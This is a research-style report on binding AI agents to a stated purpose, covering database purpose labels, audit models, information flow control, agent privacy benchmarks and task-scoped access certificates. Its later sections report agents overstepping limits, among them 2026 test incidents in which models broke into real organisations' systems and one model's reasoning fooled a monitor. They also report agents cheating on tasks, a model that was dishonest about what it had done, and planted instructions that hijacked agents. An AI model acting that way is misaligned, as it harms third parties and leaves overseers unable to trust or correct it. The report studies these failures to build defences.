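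| Customer | Limits on name | Limits on income | "Marketing" | "Direct marketing" | "Analysis" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| John | No marketing | Administration only, no marketing | Hidden | Hidden | Returned |
| Paul | None | None | Returned | Returned | Returned |
| Jack | None | No third-party marketing | Hidden | Returned | Returned |

The database applies the rules correctly every time, but an employee who wants a mailing list can type "analysis" and get all three incomes, including John's. Byun and colleagues acknowledged that relying on stated purposes "requires complete trust on the users".

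They considered two alternatives. A company could register each program with a purpose, so that the shipping program can request data only for shipping. This doesn't work for complex programs that use different data for several purposes, as AI assistants usually do. The database could also infer the purpose from the circumstances, for instance that it is shipping when someone in the shipping department looks up an address during working hours.

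A year later, *Purpose Based Access Control of Complex Data for Privacy Protection* (Byun, Bertino and Li, 2005) proposed checking the stated purpose against the user's job. A company could let only the marketing staff who send service updates claim that purpose, and only at certain times or from certain computers. This would stop many false claims, but it doesn't test whether someone who is allowed to claim a purpose is actually pursuing it. Mallory would still pass, since handling purchases is his job.

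Purpose labels can therefore prevent mistakes and some unauthorised claims, but they cannot stop someone with the right job from telling a plausible lie about their purpose. With an AI agent, the system could get the purpose from someone other than the agent. Zhu and Wang, for example, derive the permitted actions from the user's message rather than trusting the agent's account of what it is doing.

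The labels also have to be right. A bookseller knows what each column of its database contains, but a single email can cover several subjects. The one from the Lisbon traveller's sister mentions both a spare room and a lost job. Labelling the whole message "travel" would release the news about the job to the assistant, while labelling it "family" would withhold the mention of the room. The tree also makes no allowance for compatible use, so a purpose that the company did not allow fails, however close it is to one that it did.

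### What the labels cost

Byun and colleagues expected their labels to take up little space. They encoded each purpose as a single bit, so a computer could compare purposes almost instantly, and stored one label for a whole column of data if the same limits applied to every customer.

Shastri, Banakar and colleagues (2019) later measured much larger slowdowns. In *Understanding and Benchmarking the Impact of GDPR on Database Systems*, they adapted three widely used databases to a strict reading of the GDPR. On ordinary workloads, PostgreSQL ran at about half its original speed, a commercial system at between a third and a half, and Redis at a fifth.

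This two- to fivefold slowdown came mainly from monitoring and logging, not from storing purposes. Monitoring and logging turned every read of a record into a read followed by a write. In Redis, logging alone cut the speed by about 70%. These tests did not use purposes to control access.

Another of their experiments comes closer to measuring how much purpose labels slow a database. They gave PostgreSQL two indexes, one for purposes and one for users. An index is a list that helps a database find records quickly, but the database has to keep it up to date, so PostgreSQL's speed fell to 33% of the original. However, indexes of this kind made PostgreSQL about 30% faster at tasks that the GDPR requires, such as finding everything it holds about one person.

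Storage also grew. For every 10 bytes of personal data, the researchers stored 25 bytes describing its purpose, expiry date, owner and four other properties. The Redis database was 3.5 times as large as the personal data in it, and the PostgreSQL database, with its indexes, was almost six times as large. Purpose was only one of the seven properties, and the ratios would have been smaller if each record had held more personal data.

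Shastri and colleagues added these features to existing software from 2019 or earlier without trying to make them efficient, so their figures are a poor guide to the speed of a database designed for these features today. The delay would probably matter less for an AI agent than for other software, since a language model usually takes far longer to choose its next step than a database takes to find a record. Logging is also worth the delay, because nobody can audit an agent without a record of what it did.

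Few tools of this kind had reached real users by 2023. *SoK* (Birrell, Rodolitz and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 270 computer science papers on internet privacy laws. Of the 45 that dealt with tools and systems, only six described something in use by a substantial number of people. Those six could be any kind of privacy tool, so the number that enforced purposes was probably smaller.

### Purpose as part of a plan

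An auditor who doubts a stated purpose can look at what the person did. In *Formalizing and Enforcing Purpose Restrictions in Privacy Policies*, Tschantz, Datta and Wing (2012) argue that an action is for a purpose if it is part of a plan for achieving that purpose as well as possible.

On this definition, an action can be for a purpose even if the plan fails or other options were available. A doctor who orders a scan to reach a diagnosis has ordered it for that purpose even if it reveals nothing, or if the doctor could have asked for a specialist's opinion instead. But if the doctor could drop the scan from the plan and do just as well, it was not for that purpose.

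They express this with a Markov decision process, a standard mathematical model of planning under uncertainty. It has five parts:

- S is the set of possible situations.
- A is the set of possible actions.
- t(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a in situation s leads to situation s′.
- r(s, a) is a score for how well action a in situation s serves the purpose.
- γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later scores count for less.

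The value of a situation is the highest total score that a planner can expect from that point on:

V(s) = maxₐ [ r(s, a) + γ · Σ t(s, a, s′) · V(s′) ]

The sum covers every situation s′ that might follow. An action can be for the purpose only if it achieves this maximum. The model also includes the option of stopping, which scores zero, and excludes actions that add nothing once there is nothing left to gain.

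### The doctor with a private clinic

Tschantz and colleagues apply the model to a hospital doctor who also owns a private clinic that analyses X-rays. The hospital's rules allow him to send out a patient's record only for treatment. After he takes an X-ray, he can make a diagnosis immediately 90% of the time. Otherwise he needs the clinic's analysis, which leads to a diagnosis 80% of the time. A diagnosis scores 12 for treatment, and taking or sending an X-ray scores nothing in itself.

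Suppose γ is 0.9. If the X-ray is clear, an immediate diagnosis scores 12. Sending the record to the clinic first delays the diagnosis by one step and reduces its value to 0.9 × 12 = 10.8. Sending it is not part of the best plan for treatment, so if the log records that he sent it, there was a breach.

If the X-ray is unclear, sending the record has an expected score of 0.9 × 0.8 × 12 = 8.64, while stopping scores zero. A doctor who cared only about treatment would send it.

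Now suppose he cares only about his clinic's profits, and each referral scores 9. He would again send the unclear X-ray, because 9 is better than nothing. The log entry would be the same in both cases, so the auditor could not tell which purpose he had.

An auditor works out everything that someone planning for the permitted purpose might have done, and compares it with the log of what the person actually did. If nothing matches, the person broke the rule. A match doesn't prove compliance, because the person may have had another purpose that called for the same actions. Such purposes usually exist, so Tschantz and colleagues "consider proving compliance practically impossible".

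When a rule instead forbids one purpose, such as "not for profit", the auditor can conclude that the doctor obeyed it if nobody seeking a profit would have acted as the log shows. If a profit-seeker might have done the same, the audit is inconclusive.

Tschantz and colleagues don't think the uncertainty matters much, because someone whose actions all fit the permitted purpose is still doing the right thing, even if for the wrong reasons. This is persuasive in the doctor's case, because his patient needed the analysis anyway. A doctor who wanted only the fee would also refer patients with clear X-rays, and an auditor could catch him by checking more of his cases. If he referred only patients with unclear X-rays, his motive would make no difference to them.

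The argument is less persuasive for the Lisbon assistant, because the mail server's log looks the same whether the company wants the sister's email to find a room or to sell a loan. An auditor can worry less about motives only if the log records everything anyone did with the data.

Tschantz, Datta and Wing later extended the model in *Purpose Restrictions on Information Use* (2013) to represent information itself, so that an auditor could ask whether someone had used information for a given purpose. This is closer to what privacy rules govern, but an auditor would still need evidence of what happened after someone opened the email.

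### How people understand "purpose"

Earlier methods seemed to be based on the assumption that an action was for a purpose if it helped achieve that purpose. To compare this with their own definition, Tschantz and colleagues ran an online survey. They described a hospital case worker who shares a patient's record with an outside specialist, under a policy that allows this only for treatment. They varied the case worker's plan and whether the specialist succeeded. After they excluded people who misread the scenarios, 187 participants remained.

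| Case worker's plan | Did the treatment succeed? | Participants who thought the case worker obeyed the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Treat the patient | Yes | 97% |
| Treat the patient | No | 95% |
| Reduce the hospital's costs | Yes | 24% |
| Reduce the hospital's costs | No | 17% |

Most people judged the case worker by the plan. The result had a much smaller effect, although a minority accepted a cost-cutting plan that happened to help the patient.

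The scenarios stated the plan outright. This may have encouraged participants to think about plans, and it gave them information an auditor would not have. The survey supports the definition as an account of what people mean by "purpose", but that meaning depends on the plan, which a log does not record.

### What the audit assumes

The auditor's conclusions depend on the numbers in the model. In the example, a second opinion never improves a diagnosis. But if the clinic's analysis raised the score for a diagnosis from 12 to 14, sending a clear X-ray would be worth 0.9 × 14 = 12.6, and would count as good practice instead of a breach. Somebody has to choose these scores, and the doctor and the auditor might reasonably disagree about them.

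The method also assumes that people plan perfectly. In the audit, a tired doctor who sends a clear X-ray by mistake looks the same as one who wants the fee. This is a serious problem for AI agents, which also make mistakes. If the Lisbon assistant misreads a subject line and opens a bank statement, the audit would classify it as not acting for the trip, even though it was trying to. The finding would still be a useful sign that something had gone wrong, but not evidence of a hidden purpose.

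People and agents also often have several purposes at once. *On the Semantics of Purpose Requirements in Privacy Policies* (Tschantz, Datta and Wing, 2011), an earlier version of the work, acknowledges that this can make it hard to determine which purpose an action served. The traveller may want a cheap flight, a short journey and a room near her sister, and the best plan for all three may not be the best for any one of them.

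Large models take a long time to solve. Tschantz and colleagues tested their program on a doctor who could read patients' records, study medical literature or treat whoever came in. When the model tracked the doctor's last two actions, it had 1,088 situations, and an audit took up to 27 seconds. When it tracked three, it had 16,250 situations, and an audit took up to 70 minutes. Tracking a fourth action would raise the number of situations to about 288,000, by their formula. Computers have become much faster since 2012, but a mailbox with thousands of messages would still need a far larger model or a much cruder one.

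The researchers also used the program to write rules in advance, which seems more practical. They considered a doctor with access to a whole region's medical records and less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of seeing any particular patient. In their simulations, reading that patient's record counted as being for treatment only if it improved treatment about 9,700 times as much as general study did. A hospital could turn this into a simple rule that doctors may open a record only if they have a reason to expect to see the patient.

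The audit can only detect a breach after it has happened. A rule like this could help prevent one if software blocked access to the record until the patient had an appointment.

### Labels that follow data through code

Database labels and audits of requests do not control what happens to data after release. Programmers can extend control past that point by making the labels travel with the data, which is called information flow control. If a program combines two pieces of labelled data, the limits on both apply to the result.

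Some of these checks happen before a program runs. Tschantz and colleagues describe a method by Katia Hayati and Martín Abadi that uses Jif, an extension of the Java programming language. The programmer labels each input with the purposes it may be used for, and each part of the code with the purposes it serves. The compiler, which turns the code into a working program, reports an error if data labelled for one purpose could reach code labelled for another.

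*A Typestate Approach to Purpose-aware Programming* (Montas, Gollamudi and colleagues, 2026) presents PurPL, a programming language in which permitted purposes can change as a program runs. In its example, a patient joins a study of obesity and allows the researchers to use his identity number and obesity status. If the program is mistakenly written to send them his record of sexually transmitted infections instead, the compiler rejects it because that record does not carry the study's purpose. When the study ends, the program removes the purpose from his data, and the compiler rejects any attempt to enrol him again.

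The compiler can discard the labels once it has approved a program, so they need not slow the program down. But PurPL does not track every way information can travel, and Montas and colleagues think it should be combined with a system that does.

These methods can prevent a breach before any data move, which audits and logs cannot do. They work only if programmers label the code honestly and correctly. A programmer who labels an advertising function "survey" defeats the check as easily as the employee who typed "analysis". Tschantz and colleagues add that the labels do not change with circumstances. Code that sends X-rays to the clinic would be either always allowed or always forbidden, although the right answer depends on whether the X-ray is clear.

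Other systems check data flows while programs are running. One, Riverbed, groups users with similar privacy preferences and runs a separate copy of the service for each group. As *Zeph* (2021) points out, such systems rely on a trusted service or trusted hardware to enforce the rules. This is reasonable for a company that wants to control its own staff and software, but it gives less protection to people who distrust the company.

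### Meta's attempt at scale

Facebook's experience shows why a large company might need to track its data flows. In a 2021 internal memo, privacy engineers in its advertising business warned that the company had too little control over how its systems used data to promise not to use particular data for a particular purpose. They compared the data to ink poured into a lake. The news site Motherboard published the memo in April 2022. The company, by then called Meta, replied that the memo did not describe all its privacy controls and did not show that it had broken the law.

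The memo describes the company as it was in 2021. In 2024, Meta's engineers described Privacy Aware Infrastructure, a system they had built to enforce purpose limitation. Developers label data with limits on how it can be used, and the system checks those limits as the data moves between programs and databases. A team can first set the system to record violations without blocking them, fix the code that causes them, and then turn on blocking. Meta had previously relied more on separate checks at individual points in its code, which were hard to maintain as the code changed.

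This shows that a very large company considered the approach practical enough to build. The account is Meta's own, so it does not show how much of Meta's data the system covers or how many violations it misses. Meta also decides what the labels mean, so the system can stop an engineer from accidentally using restricted data for advertising but cannot stop the company from lifting the restriction.

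### Labels and language models

The company behind the Lisbon assistant could use the same approach to keep private messages out of its training data. It would label the sister's email "this trip only" and have its training software reject anything with that label. This would address the reuse that worried the Irish regulator, but only if every copy, summary and backup kept the label and the company was willing to enforce it.

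The labels are harder to use with an agent. A compiler can check the tools the assistant calls, but the assistant decides at run time what order to call them in and what text to pass between them. Once it has read the sister's email, anything it writes might draw on that email, even if it never mentions her. A cautious tracking system would therefore apply the email's limits to everything the assistant wrote afterwards.

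After a few dozen messages, a note asking a hotel for a late check-in could inherit the labels that limit how the traveller's medical letters, her bank statements and her sister's news may be used. The system would then have to block a harmless note or let someone remove the labels. If the assistant could remove them, the system would again rely on the assistant's own account of what it was doing.

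## Whether AI agents keep to an assigned task unaided

The cheapest way to bind an agent to a purpose is to write the purpose into its instructions and rely on the model to follow them. No enforcement point then refuses a request that strays. On the Lisbon trip, the assistant could leave its purpose in three ways:

- **Misreading the task.** It opens the traveller's bank statements because it wrongly judges that it needs them to book a flight.
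- **Using means nobody approved.** It finds her sister's airline password in an old email and logs in to get a member's discount.
- **Following planted instructions.** It reads an email from a stranger that tells it to forward her passport, and does so.

### More data than the task needs

A request in ordinary language rarely lists the data it requires. *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* (2026) uses the term "semantic boundary problem" for working out which data are needed. In an early test, *AgentDAM* (Zharmagambetov, Pavlova and colleagues, 2025) found that web agents built on GPT-4, Llama 3 and Claude were prone to using sensitive information that their tasks did not require.

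*PrivacyPeek* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) gave ten agents 1,182 invented tasks, with no attacker involved, and checked whether the agents obtained personal data beyond a minimum fixed in advance. In one case, the user asked for a review of a scholarship report, and a second file with the same name but a different format added details of psychiatric treatment. The share of cases in which an agent obtained excess data ranged from 6.77% for a small Llama model to 51.95% for Claude Sonnet 4.

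Agents that completed more tasks also tended to take in more data. But GPT-5.1 completed almost as many tasks as Claude Sonnet 4 and overreached in only 21% of cases, so an agent can be useful without being so intrusive. Zhang and colleagues also used a strict standard, counting data as excess if the agent could have finished the task without them, even if they were useful for checking. An agent that opened a second email to confirm the traveller's dates would fail, though a careful human assistant might open it too.

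Hu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ToolPrivacyBench*, tested what nine agents, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, pass on to their tools in 2,150 cases. In the 1,150 cases that the researchers wrote themselves, the agents scored between 92 and 98 out of 100 for completing the work. Yet when an agent had a chance to send a tool a private fact that the tool did not need, it did so between 17% and 29% of the time. The rate was about 18% for both GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Across the agents, it was 51% for support tickets, where agents write free text. In one run, GPT-5.5 completed the steps of a clinic visit but copied the patient's symptom and the last digits of a payment card into a note for administrative staff.

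Hu and colleagues did not tell the agents which facts each tool was allowed to receive. Their figures therefore measure how well the agents judged what each step needed, not whether they would break a rule.

### What an extra instruction changes

*PrivacySkills* (Biéchy, Eichler and colleagues, 2026) tested whether privacy instructions improve that judgement. Each of the 55 tasks lacked one fact, such as the airport terminal where a taxi should collect the user. The agent could ask the user, check a public page or open the user's private travel account, and all three gave the same answer.

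Five models opened the private source in 30% of runs on average, rising to 45% when the user could not reply. The rate for the most cautious model, gpt-oss-120b, rose from 10% to 42%, so its caution had depended on having a user who could reply. People use agents partly so that they can do something else, so the higher figures are more relevant to an assistant working alone.

Biéchy and colleagues then added a general instruction to prefer the least intrusive source, labels showing how intrusive each source was, or both. Zhang and colleagues separately tested a more detailed privacy instruction.

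| Test | Added guidance | Needless access before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biéchy and colleagues, five-model average | Instruction | 30.0% | 28.9% |
| Biéchy and colleagues, five-model average | Labels | 30.0% | 22.7% |
| Biéchy and colleagues, five-model average | Instruction and labels | 30.0% | 14.9% |
| Zhang and colleagues, GPT-5.1 | Detailed instruction | 20.6% | 11.8% |
| Zhang and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Detailed instruction | 48.2% | 36.5% |

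The agents already had a clear task in every case, so the "before" column shows roughly what a stated task achieves by itself. Extra guidance helped most when it combined a rule with the facts needed to apply it, but even then the agents accessed a good deal that they didn't need.

### Why a purpose does not limit means

If the assistant misreads its task or obeys a planted email, it does something the trip does not require, and an auditor who knows the purpose can object. It is harder to object when the assistant uses unapproved means to complete the task. An assistant that logs in to the sister's airline account to get a discount is working for the trip at every step. Under the planning test that Tschantz and colleagues proposed, the login might even count as part of the best plan, since it lowers the fare. The objection is that nobody gave the assistant permission to use her account, and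 the declared purpose does not cover such permission.

Even a narrow purpose leaves open how an agent may pursue it. "Book one return flight to Lisbon" specifies what the assistant should achieve, but not whose password it may use. Zhou and Zhang write that permission for one path to a goal "need not cover another". Hahn and Alva (2026), in *Privacy by Architecture Makes AI Compliance Work*, want companies to turn purposes into technical limits, such as which tools an agent may call.

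*When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents use more powerful tools than a task needs, a mild form of straying from the task. In each of 544 scenarios, an agent could choose from three limited tools and three more powerful ones, any of which could do the job. To check a calendar, for example, it could use a tool that read only the calendar or one that could also reach emails and files. Three of the eleven models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.2, used a powerful tool needlessly in fewer than 10% of scenarios. Six did so in more than 30%, including Qwen3-8B at 64.9%.

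The problem got worse when the researchers made the limited tools return temporary errors, such as a lost connection. GPT-5.2 chose a powerful tool immediately in 5 scenarios, after trying one limited tool in 13, and after trying two in 35.

Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, repeated the scenarios with eight models and told the agents how powerful each tool was. Needless use of powerful tools fell by up to 19.3 percentage points, but on most models the information mainly delayed that use until the limited tools had failed. When they also told the agents to use the least powerful tool, the share of scenarios completed without a powerful tool rose, in the best result, from 18.8% to 51.1%.

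### Cheating on ordinary tasks

The AI security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 to measure how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. For each of 20 models, it averages the share of runs with cheating across 25 scenarios. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) gives rates of 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

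Cheating overlaps only partly with departing from an assigned purpose. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) defines cheating to include tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary. An agent that tampers with its score has abandoned the user's purpose and is only pretending to serve it. But in one of Gray Swan's examples, an agent told to free up space in a shared file store did so by deleting a large file that another team was still using. It served the stated purpose by means that nobody would have approved. The overall cheating rates combine both kinds of conduct, so they cannot show how often an agent exceeded its authority.

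The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2026) used a definition closer to a breach of authority. It counted a model as cheating if it went outside the scope of a test or did something the rules explicitly prohibited. Nobody had prompted the models to cheat, but The Decoder reports that every leading model in the institute's cybersecurity tests tried to. In one example, GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns in its written reasoning about a prohibited action and then carried it out. Instructions that state the limits on means as well as the purpose are therefore not always enough to keep a model within them.

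### The 2026 incidents

In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations during tests of the models' hacking ability. It later found a fourth incident. Each test required the model to retrieve a piece of secret information from another machine, but did not specify how. Claude was told in the prompts that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected.

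*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) covers seven runs involving four models. None of the prompts specified which systems were in scope. The models kept trying to solve the exercises they had been given, and Anthropic found no sign of goals beyond them. They therefore kept to their declared purpose throughout, even though the incidents included break-ins at real companies. Anthropic still judged the conduct misaligned, because the models acted recklessly and discounted evidence that their surroundings were real.

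Clearer limits would probably have helped in one incident. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the exercise covered it. When Anthropic reran parts of the incident with clues that the attack was unauthorised, the model went ahead much less often.

Claude Mythos 5 responded less well. Its written reasoning repeatedly described its surroundings as a simulation, and stronger hints that they were real barely changed its actions. It stopped only when Anthropic gave it unambiguous evidence that they were real. This reasoning also misled one of Anthropic's monitoring programs, which flagged about 1% of the model's actions when the program could read the reasoning and about 50% when it could not. A purpose that an agent states for itself can therefore make its log less useful, much as "investigation" did in the police searches.

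In a simulated version of the incident, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in 31% and 33%. The simulation included an automated auditor that tried to provoke bad behaviour, so the improvement between models is more informative than the rates.

The problem occurred at more than one company. *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, from an internal environment that was supposed to be secure.

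In September OpenAI cancelled the October release of another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after internal tests raised safety concerns, according to *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026), a Reuters story published by CNA. OpenAI's head of safety systems told the *Wall Street Journal* that the model was worse than its predecessor in two respects. Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, reports that it pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools that might be unsafe, and that it was not always honest about what it had done. These faults are worse together than either is alone, because a user who relies on the agent's own account may never learn that it exceeded its permission.

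### Instructions planted in what an agent reads

People who write to the traveller have no authority over her assistant, but it still has to use information they send, such as a hotel's check-in time. Her instructions and the hotel's email both reach the model as text, which makes them hard for the model to tell apart.

In spring 2025, Gray Swan and UK AISI ran a public contest in which participants tried to make 22 models misbehave (Gray Swan, 2025). About 62,000 of the 1.8 million attempts succeeded, or roughly 3.4%. The Decoder reports that every system broke its own rules under attack, and that one planted instruction led an agent to open another patient's medical record.

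Those models are now old, and the total includes attacks other than planted text. The success rate also depends on how skilled and persistent the attackers were. But even at a low rate, someone whose mailbox accepts messages from anyone is still at risk, because an attacker can send many messages and needs only one to work.

### Rates in ordinary use

None of these figures measures how often agents leave their purpose in everyday work. Most of the tests use invented records and deliberately give the agent a way to overreach, which an ordinary task may not. Some models may also behave differently when they take a situation for a test. But UK AISI treats its results as lower bounds because its monitor may miss some cheating.

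Anthropic considers the behaviour in its incidents unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is asking Claude to attack anything. It searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe, but the transcripts came largely from testing and training, not from customers' work. Anthropic says it does not know how often the conditions that provoked harmful actions, such as an impossible task or unclear authorisation, arise in practice.

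Milder versions of those conditions seem common. A sold-out flight makes a booking impossible, and a request like "sort out my trip" leaves the assistant's authority unclear. Anthropic also tested models on coding tasks that were unrelated to hacking but impossible to finish without crossing the boundary of the test environment. Claude Sonnet 4.6 tried to cross it in 70% of runs, Claude Opus 5 in 15% and Claude Mythos 5.1 in none. The risk therefore extends beyond hacking exercises, but newer models can be much better at avoiding it.

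### Agents compared with employees and firms

General Motors sold driving data, and police officers searched number plates to follow former partners. An agent does not gain personally from reusing data, although the company that provides the agent may. An agent's own breaches are therefore more likely to come from poor judgement or excessive persistence than from self-interest.

Training can still create something like an incentive. Developers reward models for completing tasks, and a model can learn to earn the reward by cheating. Anthropic suspects this is the main reason some of its models cross boundaries more often than others.

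Agents can also do more damage than people before anyone notices. The runs in Anthropic's incidents lasted 10 to 34 hours of active work. The officer in Joplin spent months on searches that software could make in minutes. A fault in a model can also appear wherever companies use it, while an employee's misunderstanding of the limits of a job usually affects one workplace. Once the developer discovers the fault, it can correct it in a new version.

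The threat of dismissal or prison did not stop every officer, but it probably deters many people. It cannot deter an agent, which has no job or liberty to lose. Developers can penalise bad conduct during training, but this works only as far as the training carries over to new situations. The company that provides or uses the agent pays any fines, so it has a reason to restrict the agent's tools as well as its instructions.

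## Access rights issued for a single task

To enforce a purpose like "book a trip to Lisbon", somebody has to translate it into limits that software can test on each request, such as which tools the agent may call, which records it may read, how much it may spend and when its permission ends. Researchers have proposed several ways to do this since 2025, which differ mainly in who translates the purpose and what evidence the software checks requests against.

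### What ordinary scopes leave out

Many online services use OAuth, the standard behind buttons such as "connect your calendar", to give other software access. The user approves a list of permissions, called scopes, and an authorization server issues a token that carries them. A scope usually covers a whole kind of operation. *PAuth*, by Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, gives the example of a scope that permits transfers in general when the task requires only a transfer of $100 to Bob.

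Wei and Xiong (2026), in *Access Control for Agentic AI*, describe how a restriction gets lost. The user wants the agent to send a summary to Alice, but the credential permits the agent to send mail without limiting who receives it. The mail server then checks only whether the token is valid, so the agent could pass every check and still send the summary to anybody.

Research by Dimova and colleagues, cited in *Improving Google A2A Protocol* (2025), found that 18.5% of OAuth deployments on the web request scopes they do not need. *Delegated Authorization for Agents Constrained to Semantic Task-to-Scope Matching* (El Helou, Troiani and colleagues, 2025) describes a further problem that agents add. The agent reads the user's message and decides which scopes to request. The authorization server never receives the message, so it can check only whether the agent is eligible for those scopes. If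 the user asks for a list of search services and the agent also requests access to a list of the company's subscriptions, the server will grant both.

A newer standard, RFC 9396, lets a program attach structured details to its request for access. For a payment, these can include the amount and the recipient, so a token could permit one transfer of 340 euros to one airline. The request can therefore specify a narrow limit, but the program that wants access still writes it. *Bounded Agents* adds that such grants do not define how authority should narrow when one agent passes work to another, or which permitted operations an agent must not combine.

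### A purpose written into the token

A developer can also add a purpose field to the token, with a value such as "travel". Das (2026), in *Data-Purpose Laundering Prevention*, explains that this proves little because the party requesting access usually writes the field. If a server checks the value against an approved list, a match shows only that the requester knows which label to use. False treatment codes got medical records released in the same way.

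The field can still prevent honest mistakes, as purpose labels in a database can. If the company signs its requests, a false purpose could also be used as evidence against it later.

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) proposes converting the user's instructions into a structured permission language that people can review and software can read. It distinguishes task scoping, which limits the actions or workflows an agent may carry out, from resource scoping, which limits what the agent may access. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) considers limits on resources easier to enforce, because an agent can do so many different things. For example, a designer can list the traveller's mail folders but can't list every way an agent might arrange a trip.

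### Matching the task to its tools

El Helou and colleagues give the authorization server the information it lacks:

1. The user sends her request through a trusted proxy, which keeps a copy of her words.
2. The agent decides which tools it wants and asks for them through the same proxy.
3. The server gives a language model her words and the name and description of each requested tool, and asks whether the tool suits the task.
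4. The server issues a token that covers only the tools that pass.

The agent can still request too much access, but it can no longer misreport the task. To test the idea, El Helou and colleagues used GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, and generated tasks from 12 real collections of tools. Each task needed one to three tools, and the researchers mixed correct and incorrect requests.

| Tools the task needed | Correct decisions | Needed tools that the server approved | Approved tools that the task needed |
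|---|---|---|---|
| One | 96% | 99% | 93% |
| Two | 86% | 82% | 89% |
| Three | 72% | 57% | 81% |

When a task needed three tools, the server wrongly refused 43% of them. A task can fail if even one tool is missing, and combining the decisions for each three-tool task raised the rate of false refusals to 78%. About a fifth of the tools the server approved were not needed for the task.

The matcher did better on a public set of three-tool tasks, approving 86% of the needed tools. El Helou and colleagues attribute this to the wording of the tasks. The public tasks often listed the actions one by one, while the researchers' own tasks left the tools implicit, as a request like "Book a trip to Lisbon" does. The method therefore works best when the user has already spelled out the steps, even though the user may have hoped the agent would work them out.

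A current model would probably score higher, but nobody can tell from these results by how much. Two other weaknesses do not depend on the model's age. The researchers picked the wrong tools at random, whereas an attacker would choose one that sounded relevant. The matcher also approves tools based on their names and descriptions, so it can approve sending email without checking who will receive it.

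### Certificates derived from the request

Zhu and Wang go further and limit the contents of each call. In their design, a gateway between the agent and its tools turns the user's message into an intent certificate, a short-lived record of what the request justifies. The certificate lists which kinds of action are allowed and denied, such as reading, creating, deleting or exporting. It sets limits on records, dates and amounts, gives an expiry time and specifies whether a person must review the result. A digital fingerprint of the message ties the certificate to that one request.

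The gateway first uses the certificate to hide every tool that the request does not justify, so the agent cannot pick one by mistake. It then checks the details of each call against the certificate's bounds. If the user asked for an entry of 23.50, the gateway should reject an entry of 2,350 even though the agent chose the right tool.

A certificate comes only from the user's own authenticated message, so an email or a web page can inform the agent's plan but cannot add to its permissions. A certificate also cannot exceed the scopes that the company has already granted, so even a badly written one gives the agent no more access than it would have had without one.

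### The Lisbon request as a certificate

Suppose the traveller writes, "Book me a return flight to Lisbon and a hotel for 14 to 18 May, under 900 euros altogether." Zhu and Wang recommend splitting such a request so that permission to search does not include permission to pay. The gateway might issue two certificates.

| | Finding options | Paying |
|---|---|---|
| Issued | When she sends the request | When she has chosen a flight and a room |
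| Actions | Search and read | Pay |
| Resources | Her calendar for May, and messages about Lisbon since March | The chosen airline and hotel |
| Limits | No sending, deleting or exporting | One payment to each, 900 euros in total |
| Expires | After one hour | After ten minutes |

The assistant then asks to pay the airline 340 euros for the flight she chose. The second certificate covers the action, the recipient and the amount, so the gateway allows the payment.

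Next, the assistant opens a stranger's email with instructions to forward her passport, and it tries to do so. Neither certificate permits sending anything, so the gateway blocks the attempt no matter how thoroughly the stranger has misled the model.

The hardest part of the process is filling in the "Resources" row. The traveller never mentioned her messages, let alone a starting date, so the gateway had to infer both from her request. Access that is too narrow may cause the assistant to miss an airline voucher from January, while access that is too broad lets it read mail that has nothing to do with the trip.

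### What Zhu and Wang measured

Zhu and Wang first ran 176 synthetic tasks without a language model, using certificates they had written themselves. Of these tasks, 74 contained an attack or an ambiguity. Without certificates, all 74 either exposed a high-risk tool that the request did not justify or led the system to accept an action that went beyond the request. With certificates, none did. The gateway can therefore enforce a correct certificate.

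In a further 306 end-to-end trials, three open-weight models interpreted the requests and planned the actions. The system completed no unsafe actions. But in 40 of the 198 trials that involved an attack or an ambiguity, it accepted an action that exceeded the request and stored it as a draft for a person to review. The rate ranged from 9% to 27% across the models. In 24 cases, the action expanded on the request, for instance by raising an amount, and the certificate's bounds were too weak to stop it. The other 16 involved misleading tool descriptions.

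In a separate test, the models identified the right kind of action 73% to 85% of the time, but the right records only 18% to 58% of the time. In the Lisbon example, they would usually identify the actions as searching and paying, but would often get the details of what to search wrong.

The absence of unsafe actions is weak evidence of safety, because the system also completed none of the 108 ordinary tasks. It turned 36 of them into drafts for review, and most of the others failed because the models produced malformed calls. In the 176-task test, the underlying gateway completed no unsafe actions even without certificates. Zhu and Wang acknowledge that they ran no matching comparison with real models, so the trials do not isolate what the certificates contributed.

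Zhu and Wang also rescored the recorded trials under stricter rules. These eliminated the excess authority by removing all 40 unsafe drafts, but they also cut the already small number of useful drafts from 36 to 15. The actual loss could be different, because Zhu and Wang wrote the rules after studying these failures and did not run the models again.

### The limits of small synthetic tests

The same two researchers designed the mechanism, wrote the tasks and decided what counted as a correct answer. Their results can show that the software follows its rules and where it fails, but not how often a real person's request would produce the right limits, because real requests are vaguer and refer to things a test designer would not think of.

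The trials also cannot establish how often attacks succeed. Even 198 independent trials without a failure would be compatible with a true failure rate of about 1.5%. At that rate, there would be about five successful attacks a year on a mailbox that received one hostile message a day. The trials were also not independent, because they repeated 22 tasks with three models. And no attacker studied the system and changed tactics, as a real one would.

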